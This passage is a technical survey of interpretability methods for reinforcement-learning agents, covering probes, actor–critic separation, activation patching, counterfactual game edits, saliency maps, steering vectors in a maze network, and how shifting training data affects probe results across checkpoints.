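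Separation also doesn't show that the policy uses what a probe finds in the actor. In the corridor, a separate actor could carry the coin's colour through several layers without using it, like the lamp's colour in the earlier example, so the researcher still needs to erase the concept and measure D_π. Separation only rules out one explanation for a high probe score, that the value error put the concept there.

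Separating the actor from the critic doesn't always keep value training out of the actor's layers. Phasic policy gradient (PPG) can keep the two separate, but it periodically trains the actor's layers to predict future reward through an extra value head, with a penalty for changing the action probabilities. Garcin and colleagues ran this training after every 32 rounds of policy updates. With PPO, separation reduced the share of level information that the actor extracted, from 65.2% to 52.3%. With PPG, the share rose from 70.0% to 75.5%. Even so, both PPG and a close variant performed substantially better than PPO, apparently because they did the value training on large, varied batches. A researcher therefore can't rely on the network diagram and has to check what trained the actor's layers.

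Using separate policy and value networks is most useful when the researcher can choose how to train the agent. If an existing agent has a shared trunk, retraining it with separate networks would produce a different agent that visits different states, so findings about the new agent might not apply to the original. Testing the original agent's two heads avoids this problem and takes far less computing.

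### The diversity hypothesis

"Understanding RL Vision" (2020) reports interpretable features in CoinRun agents only when the agents had trained on many different levels. The paper proposes the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun generates new arrangements of objects, and the interpretable features were mostly objects. The paper's reason for expecting the "only if" half to hold is that a network trained on data with little variety can memorise instead of learning general features. It presents the "if" half as a strong tendency, since a feature also has to be relevant to the task.

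To test the idea, they trained two agents at each of seven sizes of training set, from 100 levels to 100,000. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features made sense, without being told the number of levels. Averaging their four scores at each size, and the two agents' success on new levels, gives the following:

| Training levels | Features judged interpretable | Unseen levels completed |
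|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 14% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 68% | 97% |
| 100,000 | 84% | 99% |

The trend is large, but the judgements were rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%. The judges could also sometimes guess the size of the training set from how smooth the value predictions were, and they stopped judging features once the trend seemed clear. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

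The 2020 study selected and displayed its features by their effect on the value, and an analysis based on the policy head could have found more features that made sense. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly throughout a level, as though the network had memorised the number of steps remaining, and the features behind it picked out irrelevant background objects. Such memorising is more useful to a critic than to an actor. With 200 training levels, Garcin and colleagues' separate critic extracted 88% of the available information about the level, while the actor extracted 52%. The loss of interpretable features might therefore have been worse on the value side.

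Later evidence is indirect and mixed. Filan trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun, using about a million steps of an RL agent's play, and probed them for the distance between the player and the coin. In frames where the coin was visible, a probe on the best layer of one network had a mean squared error of 0.86, compared with 1.83 for always guessing the average and 1.85 for an untrained network. The probe still left almost half of the variation unexplained, though the distance seems central to the task. Diverse levels evidently don't guarantee a precise linear representation of every relevant concept.

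This is only moderate evidence against the hypothesis. The networks predicted reward from recorded play and didn't choose actions, and the data came from fewer than 10,000 episodes. The reward depends on whether the player has reached the coin, which a network might detect without computing distances. The probes also averaged each channel over the whole image before making a prediction, so they could have missed a distance implicit in the positions of two active spots.

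Results from a simpler task may contradict the "only if" half. DuPlessie's *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* reports a number of human-interpretable features in deep Q-networks trained on a toy problem. They were found with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a small number of active features at a time. Many of the autoencoder's features never became active. The "only if" half could still hold, because even a toy problem's states may vary enough for the few concepts it requires. A more direct test would repeat the 2020 experiment with separate actor and critic networks, and judge the actor's features by their effect on actions and the critic's by their effect on value.

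## Constructing counterfactual inputs for an agent

Erasing a direction changes a network's activations directly. A researcher can also change one aspect of the network's input and see how its behavior changes. With a language model, the change can be as small as swapping one name in a sentence.

### Activation patching between two sentences

A language model should complete the text "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Anna gave the bag to" with "Tom". If the second "Anna" is changed to "Tom", it should predict "Anna". The two texts are a minimal pair because they have the same form, differ in one word and have different correct answers. Activation patching uses such a pair to find where in the network the difference affects the prediction.

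1. Run the model on the original text and record its preference for "Tom" over "Anna" as log-odds, m.
2. Run it on the changed text, record the new preference, m′, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the original text again, but at one layer and one word position, replace the activations with the saved ones.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the resulting preference, m_p.

The size of the effect is

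(m − m_p) / (m − m′)

which is 0 if the copied activations make no difference and 1 if they switch the answer completely. If m is 3, m′ is −3 and m_p is −1.8, the effect is 4.8 / 6, or 0.8. Repeating the last two steps for every layer and position shows where the model carries the information that decides between the names. Ma and Rui used this method when they copied activations between couplets with different rhymes.

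Each copied activation comes from a real input, whereas a mean activation may not correspond to any input. The patched run still mixes activations from two inputs, so the network may never produce that combination without patching.

### Moving one object

Suppose the robot in the room with the coin can now see the whole room, and a researcher moves the coin from the top-right corner to the top-left. This changes the coin's direction from the start, but it also shortens the distance from six moves to three, which raises the value of the starting square from 0.59 to 0.81. If patching an activation then changes the robot's behaviour, that activation might encode the coin's position, its distance or the expected reward.

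A better pair of rooms has the coin in the top-left corner of one and the bottom-right corner of the other. Both corners are three moves from the start, so the expected reward is the same and only the direction differs. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) calls an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other relevant things, and gives the example of teleporting the agent to a new position.

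If the robot's sensors cover only the adjoining squares, moving the coin from one far corner to another doesn't change the first observation, so it can't change the first action either.

Memory causes a different problem. Suppose the robot has seen the coin on the right for three steps, and the researcher moves the coin to the left before the fourth. The network's inputs now show the coin jumping, and its activations may reflect both positions. As with the agent placed in the right room without the key, the researcher has to supply a consistent history. Here that means moving the coin before the first step and replaying the robot's three moves.

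### Unusual and impossible states

Witty and colleagues distinguish states that only another policy would reach from states that no policy could reach, and this distinction also matters for counterfactual inputs. In the two-room example, being in the right room without the key is unusual but possible. An open chest with the key still untouched in the left room is impossible, because only that key opens the chest. A researcher can write the impossible state into the simulator's memory just as easily as the unusual one.

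Placing the agent in the right room without the key shows what it would do if an accident or another player put it there. When the chest is open but the key is untouched, there may be no sensible behaviour to compare the agent's with, so a strange response is weak evidence about how the network normally represents the key.

In a small gridworld, a program can list every reachable state by starting from the initial states and trying all the moves. Atari games have far too many states for this, but a researcher can still ensure that a state is reachable by getting to it through legal moves from a normal start.

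### One step or a whole episode

A single-step counterfactual compares the action probabilities for two inputs and stops there. A whole-trajectory counterfactual lets the agent play on from both states and compares what happens, for example the total discounted reward G:

single step: π(a|o′) − π(a|o)

whole trajectory: E_π[G|s′] − E_π[G|s]

The robot that goes up the left wall and then along the top shows why the choice matters. Its first three moves are up whether the coin is in the top-left or the top-right corner. Its actions at the starting square are therefore the same in both rooms, although one episode ends after three moves and the other after six. If the coin is in the bottom-right corner instead, a robot that takes the shortest route has to go right, so its first action differs from when the coin is in the top-left corner.

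Longer comparisons are harder to interpret because the two runs diverge. If they have a 10% chance of diverging at each step, they will still be together after ten steps only 35% of the time (0.9^10). An activation copied from one run to the other at step eleven will then usually carry the robot's location as well as the concept of interest.

Using the same random numbers in both runs removes the differences due to chance, but not those due to the edit. The researcher can instead force both runs to take the same recorded actions and compare the probabilities the network assigns to each action at each step. This works until the edit blocks a recorded action or ends the episode early. Text written by a language model also diverges after an edit, but many patching experiments avoid this problem because they measure only the next-token prediction.

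### Saliency maps in Atari

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Most methods blur, mask or recolour some pixels and measure how the output changes, which produces images that would never appear in the agent's game. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on deep RL and found 46 claims about agents, from 11 papers, that relied on such maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

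Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations that saliency maps had suggested. Their agents had no memory and played Breakout and Amidar in ToyBox, a version of the Atari games that lets researchers edit the game state.

In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The map highlighted a tunnel through the wall, which fits a popular account that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that account is right, shifting the bricks sideways should move the highlight along with the tunnel and leave its strength about the same. But the highlight weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Mirroring the bricks didn't preserve the pattern either, even when the researchers also mirrored the ball and paddle.

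This result weakens the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but it doesn't show that the agent never does, because the test measured the highlight and not where the ball went. Shifting the bricks by a few pixels also creates a wall that can't occur in ordinary play. The mirrored walls are a fairer test, since a player could in principle make one by knocking out the opposite bricks.

In Amidar, the saliency map often highlighted the displayed score. One explanation was that the agent used the score to track its progress through a game that always runs the same way. Researchers held the score constant, counted it down from 3,000, reset it to zero every few steps, or repeatedly replaced it with random numbers. Every edit changed the reward the agent collected, usually because it died early, and the resets and random numbers clearly made it play worse. The strength of the highlight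 hardly changed. Across the edits, the correlations between changes in reward and changes in the highlight were only 0.04 to 0.27, and just one was statistically significant. The agent's play depended on the displayed score, but the map couldn't show how.

The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, because the map seemed to highlight enemies more when they were close. When the researchers moved enemies nearer or further away, the correlation between distance and highlight was between −0.06 and 0.04 for each of the five enemies. The pattern was also absent from 1,000 frames of ordinary play, in which the correlation was positive for two enemies and negative for three, so in this case the researchers could have rejected the explanation without editing anything.

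The same test applies to a probe's output. If the probe detects tunnels, its output should track the tunnel when the bricks move. But Atrey and colleagues warn that their approach would not work well for repeated edits when the agent has memory.

### Cheese in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports more success with edited inputs. The network controls a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. It has 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and it takes an image of the whole maze as input. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Using three distances in the maze, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. Always answering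 "yes" was 71.4% accurate, so the distances recovered 0.38 of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers looked at these grids and found 11 channels that seemed to mark the position of the cheese. To test this, they copied the 11 channels from a run on one maze into a run on another and checked the action at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The most probable action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

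The 11% comes from the reverse of a minimal pair, in which the cheese stays put while the rest of the maze changes. If the channels carried only the cheese's position, copying them between such mazes should have no effect, so the 11% suggests that they carry other information too. The 40% is harder to judge, because moving the cheese need not change which way the mouse should turn. Moving the cheese also steered the mouse better than any edit to the channels did, so the channels are not the whole mechanism.

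Mini and colleagues also built true minimal pairs by running the network on the same maze with and without the cheese, with the mouse at its starting square both times. The difference between the two sets of activations is the "cheese vector":

v = h(maze, cheese) − h(maze, no cheese)

In a test on 100 mazes, subtracting the vector v as the mouse moved made it much less likely to choose the route to the cheese. Adding v had no effect, perhaps because the network already registers the cheese and a stronger signal makes no difference. A researcher who had only tried adding v might have concluded that it played no part in the mouse's behaviour.

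The network never received a maze without cheese during training, because episodes ended when the mouse reached the cheese. The cheese vector could therefore reflect the network's response to an unfamiliar maze as well as to the missing cheese. This doesn't seem to have done much harm, because after the subtraction the mouse often behaved as though it were ignoring the cheese. Comparing mazes with the cheese in two different positions, both inside the training region, would avoid the problem.

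In another experiment, the researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large positive value, and the mouse often went towards the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they took the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to each square. The average over all squares in 13 × 13 mazes was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. On a ten-step path, that difference would roughly double the chance that the mouse goes straight to the target, from 1.3% to 2.6%.

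### Patching a chess network

Chess is also well suited to activation patching. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without its usual search. They patched activations between similar positions with different best moves. The network is a transformer that treats each square much as a language model treats a token, so they could patch one square at a time.

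Patching activations at the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large effect on the move a chess network chose now. A probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where the network found a single best line of play. The patching result is better evidence than the probe that the network uses this information. But a small change to a chess position can affect many concepts at once, since moving one pawn may open lines for several other pieces.

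### Moving the coin in CoinRun

In standard CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that just runs right behave alike. jbkjr and Langosco's team put the coin in random places instead (*Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, 2021). The agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. The published network from *Understanding RL Vision* did the same, even though one of its features had seemed to detect coins and raise the predicted value.

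The team applied the attribution tools from the 2020 study to the altered levels to find out whether the value head also ignored the coin. The coin generally no longer received any positive attribution. They also derived a new set of features from play on these levels. Several included coins mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, but none seemed to detect coins independently of their surroundings. jbkjr and Langosco called these results "somewhat inconclusive".

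Jacob Hilton, first author of the 2020 study, replied in the comments. He agreed that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level rather than the coin, but raised several problems with the analysis of its features. The team had changed more than the coin's position, because the network had trained on the original CoinRun and the altered levels came from the slightly different Procgen version, which lacks the grey squares in the top-left corner of the screen.

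Hilton also pointed out that the team had used the altered levels both to choose the most important directions in the activations and to compute the attributions. A coin direction might still have affected the value on these levels, but too weakly to be chosen. He suggested choosing the directions on unaltered levels and then computing their attributions on the altered ones.

A drop in attribution could have two causes. Suppose a coin direction has an activation of 1 on ordinary levels and each unit of activation adds 0.30 to the value, but on altered levels its attribution falls from 0.30 to 0.06. The early layers may be responding less to the coin, giving an activation of 0.2. Or the activation may still be 1, with the later layers adding only 0.06 per unit. Patching could distinguish these cases, because copying the ordinary activation into the altered run would raise the value by 0.24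 in the first and leave it unchanged in the second. Hilton thought both causes probably contributed.

No one answered Hilton in the post's five comments, though another commenter, adamShimi, also questioned comparing features found in different environments. The later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, didn't run Hilton's check but did compare the predicted value for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This simpler test doesn't require choosing directions, so it avoids Hilton's objection about using the altered levels twice. It doesn't show whether the network fails to detect a coin in an unfamiliar place or detects it without changing the value. A probe for the coin, fitted and tested on altered levels, could help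 distinguish these two explanations.

The paper also describes a whole-trajectory test in which the agent could pass through the wall at the end of the level. The agent did so all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the predicted value was highest just before the wall. The paper concludes that the actor had learned to move right while the critic had learned to value the wall. This fits the results, but the states beyond the wall are impossible in the normal game, and the agent had never needed to learn to stop at the wall because reaching the coin had always ended the episode. The test is therefore good evidence of what the agent does by default when nothing stops it, but weaker evidence that it has a settled goal of moving right.

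### Are edits to games cleaner than edits to text?

A simulator gives researchers much more control over inputs than text does. Replacing "Anna" with "Tom" in a sentence also changes the name's usual gender, its frequency in the training text, and perhaps the number of tokens. In ToyBox, a researcher can move one enemy and know that the rest of the game state is unchanged. A program can also make thousands of such pairs and check them against the rules, much as Lovering and colleagues' program did for patterns in Hex.

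This advantage is limited to the variables that the game's programmers chose. Atrey and colleagues note that an agent may divide up its world differently. Moving an enemy changes one pair of coordinates, but it may also close an escape route and lower the expected reward. Even a legal edit can produce a situation that is unfamiliar to the agent. A language model has usually read many sentences about people called Anna and many about people called Tom, while the CoinRun agent had only found coins at the end of a level.

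Games therefore allow more precise edits, but edited text is usually easier to keep similar to the training data. The maze network was a favourable case because it had no memory and had trained on 100,000 different mazes, but the cheese-free maze in each pair was still unlike the mazes it had trained on.

One way to get inputs the agent has seen before is to search its recorded episodes for pairs of states that differ in only one variable. Suppose six independent variables describe each state and each takes ten equally common values. Ten thousand steps give about 50 million pairs of states, and roughly 450 of them will match on five chosen variables and differ on the sixth. The agent reached both states in each pair by itself, but their histories may differ, which matters if the agent has a memory.

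Variables in real games depend heavily on one another, so the search may find many pairs for one concept and none for another. The researcher still needs the simulator to produce the right room with and without the key.

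## How changing data and targets during training affect probes

To find out when an agent learned a concept, a researcher has to compare probes across checkpoints. From one checkpoint to the next, the agent visits different states, its value head trains towards different targets, and its network produces different activations for the same observation. Any of these changes can raise a probe's score, so a rising score isn't enough to show that the network has learned the concept.

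### Moving value targets

Training is non-stationary when the data distribution or the prediction targets change as the network learns. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) points out that this happens in RL even in a fixed environment. An early policy that acts at random stays close to where episodes begin, while a better one reaches states further away. The correct values change along with the policy, and the value head usually trains towards targets that include its own predictions.

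After k rounds of training, the one-step target for a state s is

y_k(s) = r + γV_k(s′)

where V_k(s′) is the value head's current prediction for the next state. In the room with the coin, say the robot always goes up the left wall and then along the top. Its value head starts by predicting 0 everywhere, and each round brings every prediction exactly to its target. In the first round, only the square beside the coin has a target above 0, namely 1. In the second round, the square before it has a target of 0.9. The effect of the reward moves back one square per round, so the starting corner has a target of 0 for five rounds and 0.59 in the sixth, although the robot's route never changed.

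Changing the policy also changes the probe's targets. If the clumsier robot, which succeeds only half the time at the last move, learns to take the coin at once, the true value of the starting corner rises from 0.54 to 0.59. A researcher who probes for value at two checkpoints therefore has to specify whether the probe should predict the expected return of each checkpoint's own policy or that of one fixed policy at both checkpoints.

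One-step targets also affect the order of learning. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, split a value function into patterns, each of which is multiplied by some number λ, on average, from one step to the next. A pattern with λ = 1 is constant, and one with λ = −1 switches sign at every step. For a fixed policy and a separate table entry for each state, the error in each pattern shrinks in proportion to

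exp(−t(1 − γλ))

where t is training time. With γ at 0.9, the exponent is −0.1t for the constant pattern and −1.9t for the alternating one, which therefore converges 19 times as fast. If the agent trained directly on the true values, all the patterns would converge at the same rate. A quantity that changes abruptly might thus become readable at an earlier checkpoint than one that changes slowly, simply because of the targets. In a neural network this is only a tendency, since such networks usually find smooth functions easier to fit.

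### Crossing two networks with two data sets

Imagine that a probe has a recovery of 0.60 at an early checkpoint and 0.85 at a late one, each measured on the agent's own rollouts at the time. To find the source of the gain, a researcher can save the observations from both sets of rollouts, run both networks on both recordings, and fit a new probe in each of the four cases. With invented recovery scores, the results might be:

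| | Early data | Late data |
|---|---|---|
| Early network | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Late network | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Switching from early to late data adds 0.20 with either network, while switching from the early to the late network adds 0.05 on either data set, so most of the apparent gain of 0.25 comes from the data. Perhaps the late agent spends more time in states where the concept is easy to read.

The split is this clean only because the effects are additive. If the early network on late data and the late network on early data had both scored 0.65, changing the data first would add 0.05 and changing the network afterwards would add 0.20. In the opposite order, changing the network would add 0.05 and changing the data would add 0.20. Neither order is more correct, so the researcher should report all four scores.

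Each case needs a new probe because a network can keep information but move it. At the early checkpoint, one unit might encode information about the key and another about the room, and by the late checkpoint they might have swapped. The early probe would read the room instead of the key, while a new probe would work as well as the early one did originally. Testing the early probe on the late network is still useful for checking whether the direction has moved.

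Probes of both networks can use the same labels for a recording, unless the concept is about the agent's future, as it was for Bush and colleagues.

This design works poorly when the two sets of states barely overlap. For example, the early agent might almost never leave the left room, while the late agent spends nearly all its time in the right one. A low score for the early network on late data could then mean that it hasn't learned the concept at all or has learned it only for the left room. The four scores can't distinguish these explanations, and they don't show how either network would respond to states in between. Restricting the comparison to shared states helps only if there are enough of them to detect a small difference between the networks.

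Even with plenty of overlap, the split describes the scores without showing what caused the learning. The late network may have improved by 0.05 only because the agent had started visiting new states. To test that, the researcher would have to train another network without the change in data.

### AlphaZero on a fixed set of chess positions

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) kept the data fixed and varied the network in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, and its chess network has a trunk of 20 blocks that feeds a policy head and a value head. The value head trains on the final results of games rather than on one-step targets. Its predictions still influence those results somewhat, because in 80% of the games a player resigned once the value head gave it an expected score of 5% or less.

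The researchers trained the network for a million steps and fitted linear probes at each block and at many checkpoints. They drew 100,000 human games at random from the ChessBase archive, removed duplicate positions, and used the remaining positions for the probes. For concepts with numerical values, they used 100,000 positions to fit each probe, 30,000 to choose its settings and 30,000 to test it. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the two classes and reported 2 × accuracy − 1, which equals recovery when the majority-class accuracy is 50%. They sampled individual positions rather than whole games, so one game could supply both fitting and test positions, but near-duplicates were probably rare because they sampled only about 1.6 positions per game.

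All the concepts were functions of the network's input, so the labels were the same at every checkpoint. Some concepts came from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and the researchers wrote another 116, such as whether a piece is pinned. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw input and to random targets.

Scores for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 training steps. The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation did very badly at first, started to improve after 16,000 steps and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 steps onwards, the probe applied after ten blocks explained more than 75% of the variation in the evaluation. A second training run gave similar results. Because the positions and labels were fixed, these gains must have come from changes in the network.

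Some behavioural evidence also supports this timing. Before seeing the other quantitative results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, examined 100 games between each pair of successive versions. He thought the version from 16,000 steps often misjudged the value of the pieces in complex positions, whereas the version from 32,000 steps valued them well. In a separate analysis, several concepts helped to predict the value head's output, and material was the first to do so, starting at 16,000 steps.

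In well-trained networks, probes detect threats and differences in piece count best in an early block and much less well in later blocks. The network may use such concepts in intermediate calculations and then discard them, or encode them in a form that a linear probe can't read. A researcher who tracked only the last block through training could mistake this drop for a failure to learn the concepts.

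The fixed positions make the checkpoints comparable, but they don't show how readable a concept was in the positions AlphaZero was training on at the time. Its training began with a million positions from random games, which look very different from human games. A low score for an early network may therefore partly reflect unfamiliar positions. The untrained policy head spread its probability almost evenly over White's 20 possible first moves, an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, three runs had entropies of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to an even choice among seven or eight moves. Top-level human play at the end of the twentieth century had an entropy of 1.87 bits, equivalent to an even choice among fewer than four moves.

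Separate runs of AlphaZero also came to prefer different moves. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. The positions from human games may include many that a given run would seldom reach and omit others that it often reaches. McGrath and colleagues could have added positions from early and late self-play fairly easily, because a program can compute the labels for any position.

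McGrath and colleagues expected the timing of the rise in familiar openings to depend on the training schedule as well. The network that generated the games received new weights every 1,000 steps, and they expected that faster or slower updates would have changed when the rise began. The supply of random games lasted less than 250 steps, so it can't explain why the rise began only after about 25,000 steps.

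### One set of texts for language models

A fixed test set suits language-model pretraining better than reinforcement learning because a language model doesn't choose its training text. A sample of that text is a fair test for every checkpoint unless the developers change the mixture during training. The model's representations still change, however, so a probe trained on one checkpoint may fail on the next.

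*PRISM* (2026) applies the same idea to later stages of training, running identical text through language models before and after mid-training (an extra stage after pretraining), and again after RL. It compares the activations using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two networks arrange the same inputs. Mid-training changed the arrangement differently in different models, while RL hardly changed it, with CKA scores above 0.998 out of 1.

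An old probe can fail even when the CKA score is perfect, because rotating all the activations leaves CKA unchanged but alters the weights a probe needs. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) notes that a direction found before RL training may not stay fixed during it.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a larger change using a sparse autoencoder whose features stayed fixed during RL. Of the features active before or after RL, 71.6% were active both times. With 32 features active at a time, as in this autoencoder, that corresponds to about 27 in common. The autoencoder left more than half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so the true change could be quite different. *PRISM* averaged activations over each text, and these averages can keep nearly the same arrangement while individual features switch on and off, so the two results needn't conflict.

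### Lasting effects of earlier data

Changing the data during training can affect a network long after the changes stop. Igl and colleagues first tested this with image classification, where they could alter the data without altering an agent's behaviour. They trained networks for 2,500 passes over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and modified the data during the first 1,000 passes. In one version, the network began with a small fraction of the images and gradually received the rest. In another, every label was wrong at first and the researchers gradually corrected them. In the third, they did the same but chose new wrong labels after each pass. The last 1,500 passes used the full, correct data. Final accuracy on the training images was almost unaffected, but accuracy on new images was considerably lower in all three versions and didn't recover.

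They suspected that networks reuse old features that are good enough instead of learning better ones. To test this, they trained networks first on modified data and then on correct data, and after each stage fitted a linear classifier, effectively a probe, to the frozen network. Final accuracy was close to normal when the first-stage features supported only about 30% accuracy on the real task, but markedly lower when they supported about 60%. This fits the idea that networks keep features they can still use. It also makes dead units an unlikely main cause of the lower accuracy, since they would be expected to do at least as much harm in the networks whose first-stage features were nearly useless.

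For RL agents, they proposed relearning in a fresh network. At intervals, a newly initialised student learns to imitate the current agent on its recent data, then takes the agent's place and continues training. The student's loss is

α_π D_KL(π_old ‖ π_new) + α_V (V_old − V_new)² + RL terms

where D_KL measures the difference between the two sets of action probabilities. The weights α_π and α_V shrink to zero during the copying phase. Because the student learns from an agent that is already fairly good, it experiences less change than that agent did.

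In Multiroom, an agent must cross one to four randomly arranged rooms to reach a goal. Relearning improved the average return over 12 seeds, with larger gains on layouts with more rooms. In six Procgen games, with 500 training levels each, relearning improved average performance on unseen levels. In one of these games, Climber, performance improved on unseen levels but not on the training levels, as one would expect if the fresh network had learned better features for much the same behaviour.

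These gains may not come entirely from reducing non-stationarity. Igl and colleagues acknowledge that copying a network into a fresh one of the same design can improve accuracy on new data even when the training data never change. In their main experiments, the student network learned from the same batches as the agent while the agent was still changing, so the student's targets also changed somewhat.

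Lyle and colleagues copied agents only after their training had finished. In four Atari games, new networks trained to imitate an agent's choice of action were more consistent than the agent when the researchers added noise to the image, and in three games they played about as well as the agent. In Procgen, copying the policies of agents trained on ten levels of a game raised scores on unseen levels in several games, including Bigfish and Climber. Lyle and colleagues attribute this to the fixed targets and the absence of one-step value learning.

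Two agents that behave almost identically on their training levels may have different features because their training histories differ. A researcher who fits and tests probes only on those levels could miss the difference, so the tests should also include unseen levels.

### Lost plasticity and more stable representations

Much recent work concerns loss of plasticity, a gradual decline in a network's ability to learn anything new. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, define plasticity as the share of the error on a new task that a network can remove in a fixed number of updates:

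P = (L_before − L_after) / L_before

The targets of the new task are the network's current outputs plus the sine of a random angle, so the starting loss is always about 0.5 per output. Plasticity is the fraction of this loss that the network removes through training, so a network that reduces it to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8. This test updates the network's weights, but probing leaves them frozen, so a network with little plasticity left could still give high probe scores for concepts it learned earlier.

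Bordne and Biedenkapp trained agents on three simulated movement tasks, with varying amounts of noise in the observations or actions. Plasticity fell most early in training. Resets of all the networks every 200,000 steps improved results on the two harder tasks, and their relative advantage grew with observation noise. In the hardest noisy settings, runaway value predictions did more damage than the gradual loss of plasticity. Resets complicate probing, since a checkpoint saved just after one is close to an untrained network. A researcher who didn't know the schedule might think the agent had suddenly forgotten a concept.

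*The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) treats changing data and self-referential targets as separate causes of lost plasticity. It proposes restoring the size of the updates by giving less weight to some of the agent's stored experience.

Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, try to make the representation itself more stable. They model the value head as a set of linear weights that keeps chasing a moving target. Take one direction in which the activations have variance λ, and let the average product of activation and target drift at a steady rate β. Their equation for the tracking error then implies that the weight settles at a distance of

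β / (2λ²)

from its ideal value. For the same drift, halving the variance makes the weight lag four times as far behind. They therefore added a penalty that spreads the activations evenly in all directions, following a bell-shaped distribution. With a value-based algorithm, learning improved in 51 of 57 Atari games. In the games they examined more closely, fewer units went silent, and the activations no longer collapsed into a few directions.

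The theory assumes that the variances stay constant during training, which is only roughly true even with the penalty. Spreading the variance more evenly might make probe scores easier to compare across checkpoints, because a concept would be less likely to lie in a direction with very little variance. But Saheb Pasand and colleagues mainly measured reward, silent units and the number of directions in use, which don't show whether probes could read particular concepts any better.

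### Obsolete circuits and cloned agents

Nanda guessed that RL leaves "vestigial organs" in a network, meaning circuits that were useful early in training but later became obsolete. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. He proposed training a second network to copy the agent's raw action scores, working out how this clone works, and looking for the same circuits in the original. He expected the main circuits to be similar in both networks and the clone to be cleaner.

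The closest evidence for obsolete circuits is the old features that Igl and colleagues described. However, the trained networks apparently still used those features, and an obsolete circuit would no longer affect the output. Their image experiments are slight evidence against a build-up of obsolete circuits, because networks that began with nearly useless features ended up with activations spread over fewer directions than networks that began with mediocre ones. But Igl and colleagues trained with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights and would tend to remove unused circuits.

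Other researchers have copied agents for different purposes. *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability* (2022) copies policies into new networks to get clearer saliency maps. It reports that copying alone made the policies only slightly more robust to attacks. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) convert networks into simpler models, which may be easier to read but have no neural circuits to compare with the agent's. None of this work, including the studies by Igl and Lyle and their colleagues, tests Nanda's guess directly.

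Combining checkpoints with a clone could directly test whether a concept is left over from earlier training. Suppose a probe's recovery stays at 0.9, but erasing the concept's direction shifts the action probabilities by 30 points at an early checkpoint and by only 0.5 points at the end, no more than a random edit does. The concept may be left over, or it may simply pass through the network from the observation, as the lamp's colour could. If a probe on the clone also has a recovery of 0.9 on the same recordings, the concept is more likely to be passing through. A recovery of 0.1 on the clone would suggest that the concept is left over in the original.

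The clone should copy the agent's value predictions as well as its action scores. In the corridor with gold and silver coins, a clone trained only on the action scores wouldn't need to encode the metal. The researcher might then conclude that the agent's encoding of the metal is obsolete, even though the agent uses it to predict reward.

The choice of recordings also affects what a clone learns. In the two-room task, a clone trained on recordings of an agent that tracks the key could use only the room and still match the agent in nearly every recorded state. The clone's circuit might look cleaner, but it would misrepresent how the original works. Placing both networks in the right room without the key could reveal the difference.

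## Open checkpoints and replication

A researcher can repeat a probe result by downloading the original agent and redoing the analysis, which tests whether the published scores are right. Training a new agent by the same method and probing it tests whether the finding holds for more than one network.

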